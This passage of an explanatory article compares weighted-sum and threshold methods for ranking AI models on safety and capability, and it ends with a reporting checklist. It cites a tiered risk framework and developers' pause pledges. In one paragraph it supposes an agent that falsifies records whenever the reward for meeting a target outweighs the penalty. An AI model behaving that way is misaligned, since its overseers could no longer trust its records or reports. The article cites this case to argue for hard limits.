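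where w is the weight on safety. For the 18 models, o3-mini has the highest V as long as w is below about 0.80, and Llama-3.1-8B has the highest V above that. A buyer who is unsure whether safety deserves half or three quarters of the weight can therefore stop worrying and choose o3-mini, as far as these two tests go.

No choice of weights gives Claude-3-Haiku or Llama-3.1-70B the highest weighted sum, although each was the right choice under one of the limits. On a graph of safety against capability, both lie below the straight line that joins Llama-3.1-8B and o3-mini, and a point below such a line can't have the highest weighted sum. An evaluator therefore can't always find weights that reproduce a limit.

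A safety weight of 80% is meaningless unless the evaluator also specifies the safety and capability scales. Adding a constant to every capability score doesn't affect the comparison, but stretching the scale does. For example, correcting GPQA for guessing divides the gaps between models by 0.75. The preferred model then switches from o3-mini to Llama-3.1-8B at a safety weight of 0.84 instead of 0.80.

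A more serious objection is that a weighted sum lets a high enough capability score make up for almost any unsafe conduct. With w = 0.5, o3-mini gets 0.771. A model with perfect GPQA accuracy and a safety score of 0.55 ranks higher, at 0.775, although its unsafe rate is almost twice as high. A limit on the unsafe rate prevents this by excluding models with unacceptable conduct, and the weighted sum can then rank the models that pass.

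Li, Fung and colleagues make a similar argument about how an agent makes decisions. They want developers to train agents to treat ethical, legal and safety rules as limits on which plans are available, instead of as penalties to trade off against reward. An agent that weighs a penalty for falsifying records against the reward for meeting a target will falsify them whenever the reward is large enough.

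#### A limit with more than one level

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) shows how limits can work for the most serious risks. It covers seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and self-replication. Each area has a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk. Below the yellow line, a developer can deploy the model as usual and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the developer must strengthen safeguards and control the release. Above the red line, the developer must stop development or deployment until the risk comes down.

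The middle zone makes the cutoff less abrupt than in the table above, where a difference of 0.01 decided the result. Each area also has its own lines, so a good result on one risk can't make up for a bad result on another. The lab also tested 18 models available by July 2025 on 12 capability benchmarks, but it didn't allow more risk for models with high capability scores. The lab placed none of the models above a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the lab could not rule out that most were also in that zone for biological and chemical risks.

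Such limits are useful only to the extent that test scores track real danger. Because R leaves out severity and the number of uses, a limit on R alone may be too strict for a homework helper and far too loose for an agent that runs a laboratory.

#### Who chooses the limit or the weights

No benchmark can supply the limit or the weights, because these express how much harm is acceptable for a given benefit. A benchmark's author is poorly placed to decide that for everyone. If the likely harm falls on a company and its customers, the company can set the limit, provided the customers know about the limit and can hold the company responsible. If the harm could fall on people who never agreed to the risk, as when a model assists a biological attack, a public authority has the better claim to decide.

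The weakness of letting developers set the limit is that they can move it when it starts to constrain them. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached red lines. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. This makes commercial sense, but a limit that developers relax under competition constrains them little more than a weight would. Whoever chooses the limit should do so before seeing the results, and publish any later change with the reason for it.

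### A reporting checklist

An evaluator who compares models on safety and capability should:

- state the decision that the comparison is meant to inform;
- publish both scores for every model, with the version of each test, the scorer and the number of items;
- count refusals, failed attempts and unusable outputs separately;
- plot the scores before fitting a line, and give an error margin for each correlation, slope and residual;
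- show the results for each developer, and check whether leaving one out changes the conclusion;
- list the dominated models, and say how many test items would have to change to alter the list;
- for any limit or weight, give its value and scale, who chose it and when, and which model a slightly different value would have selected.
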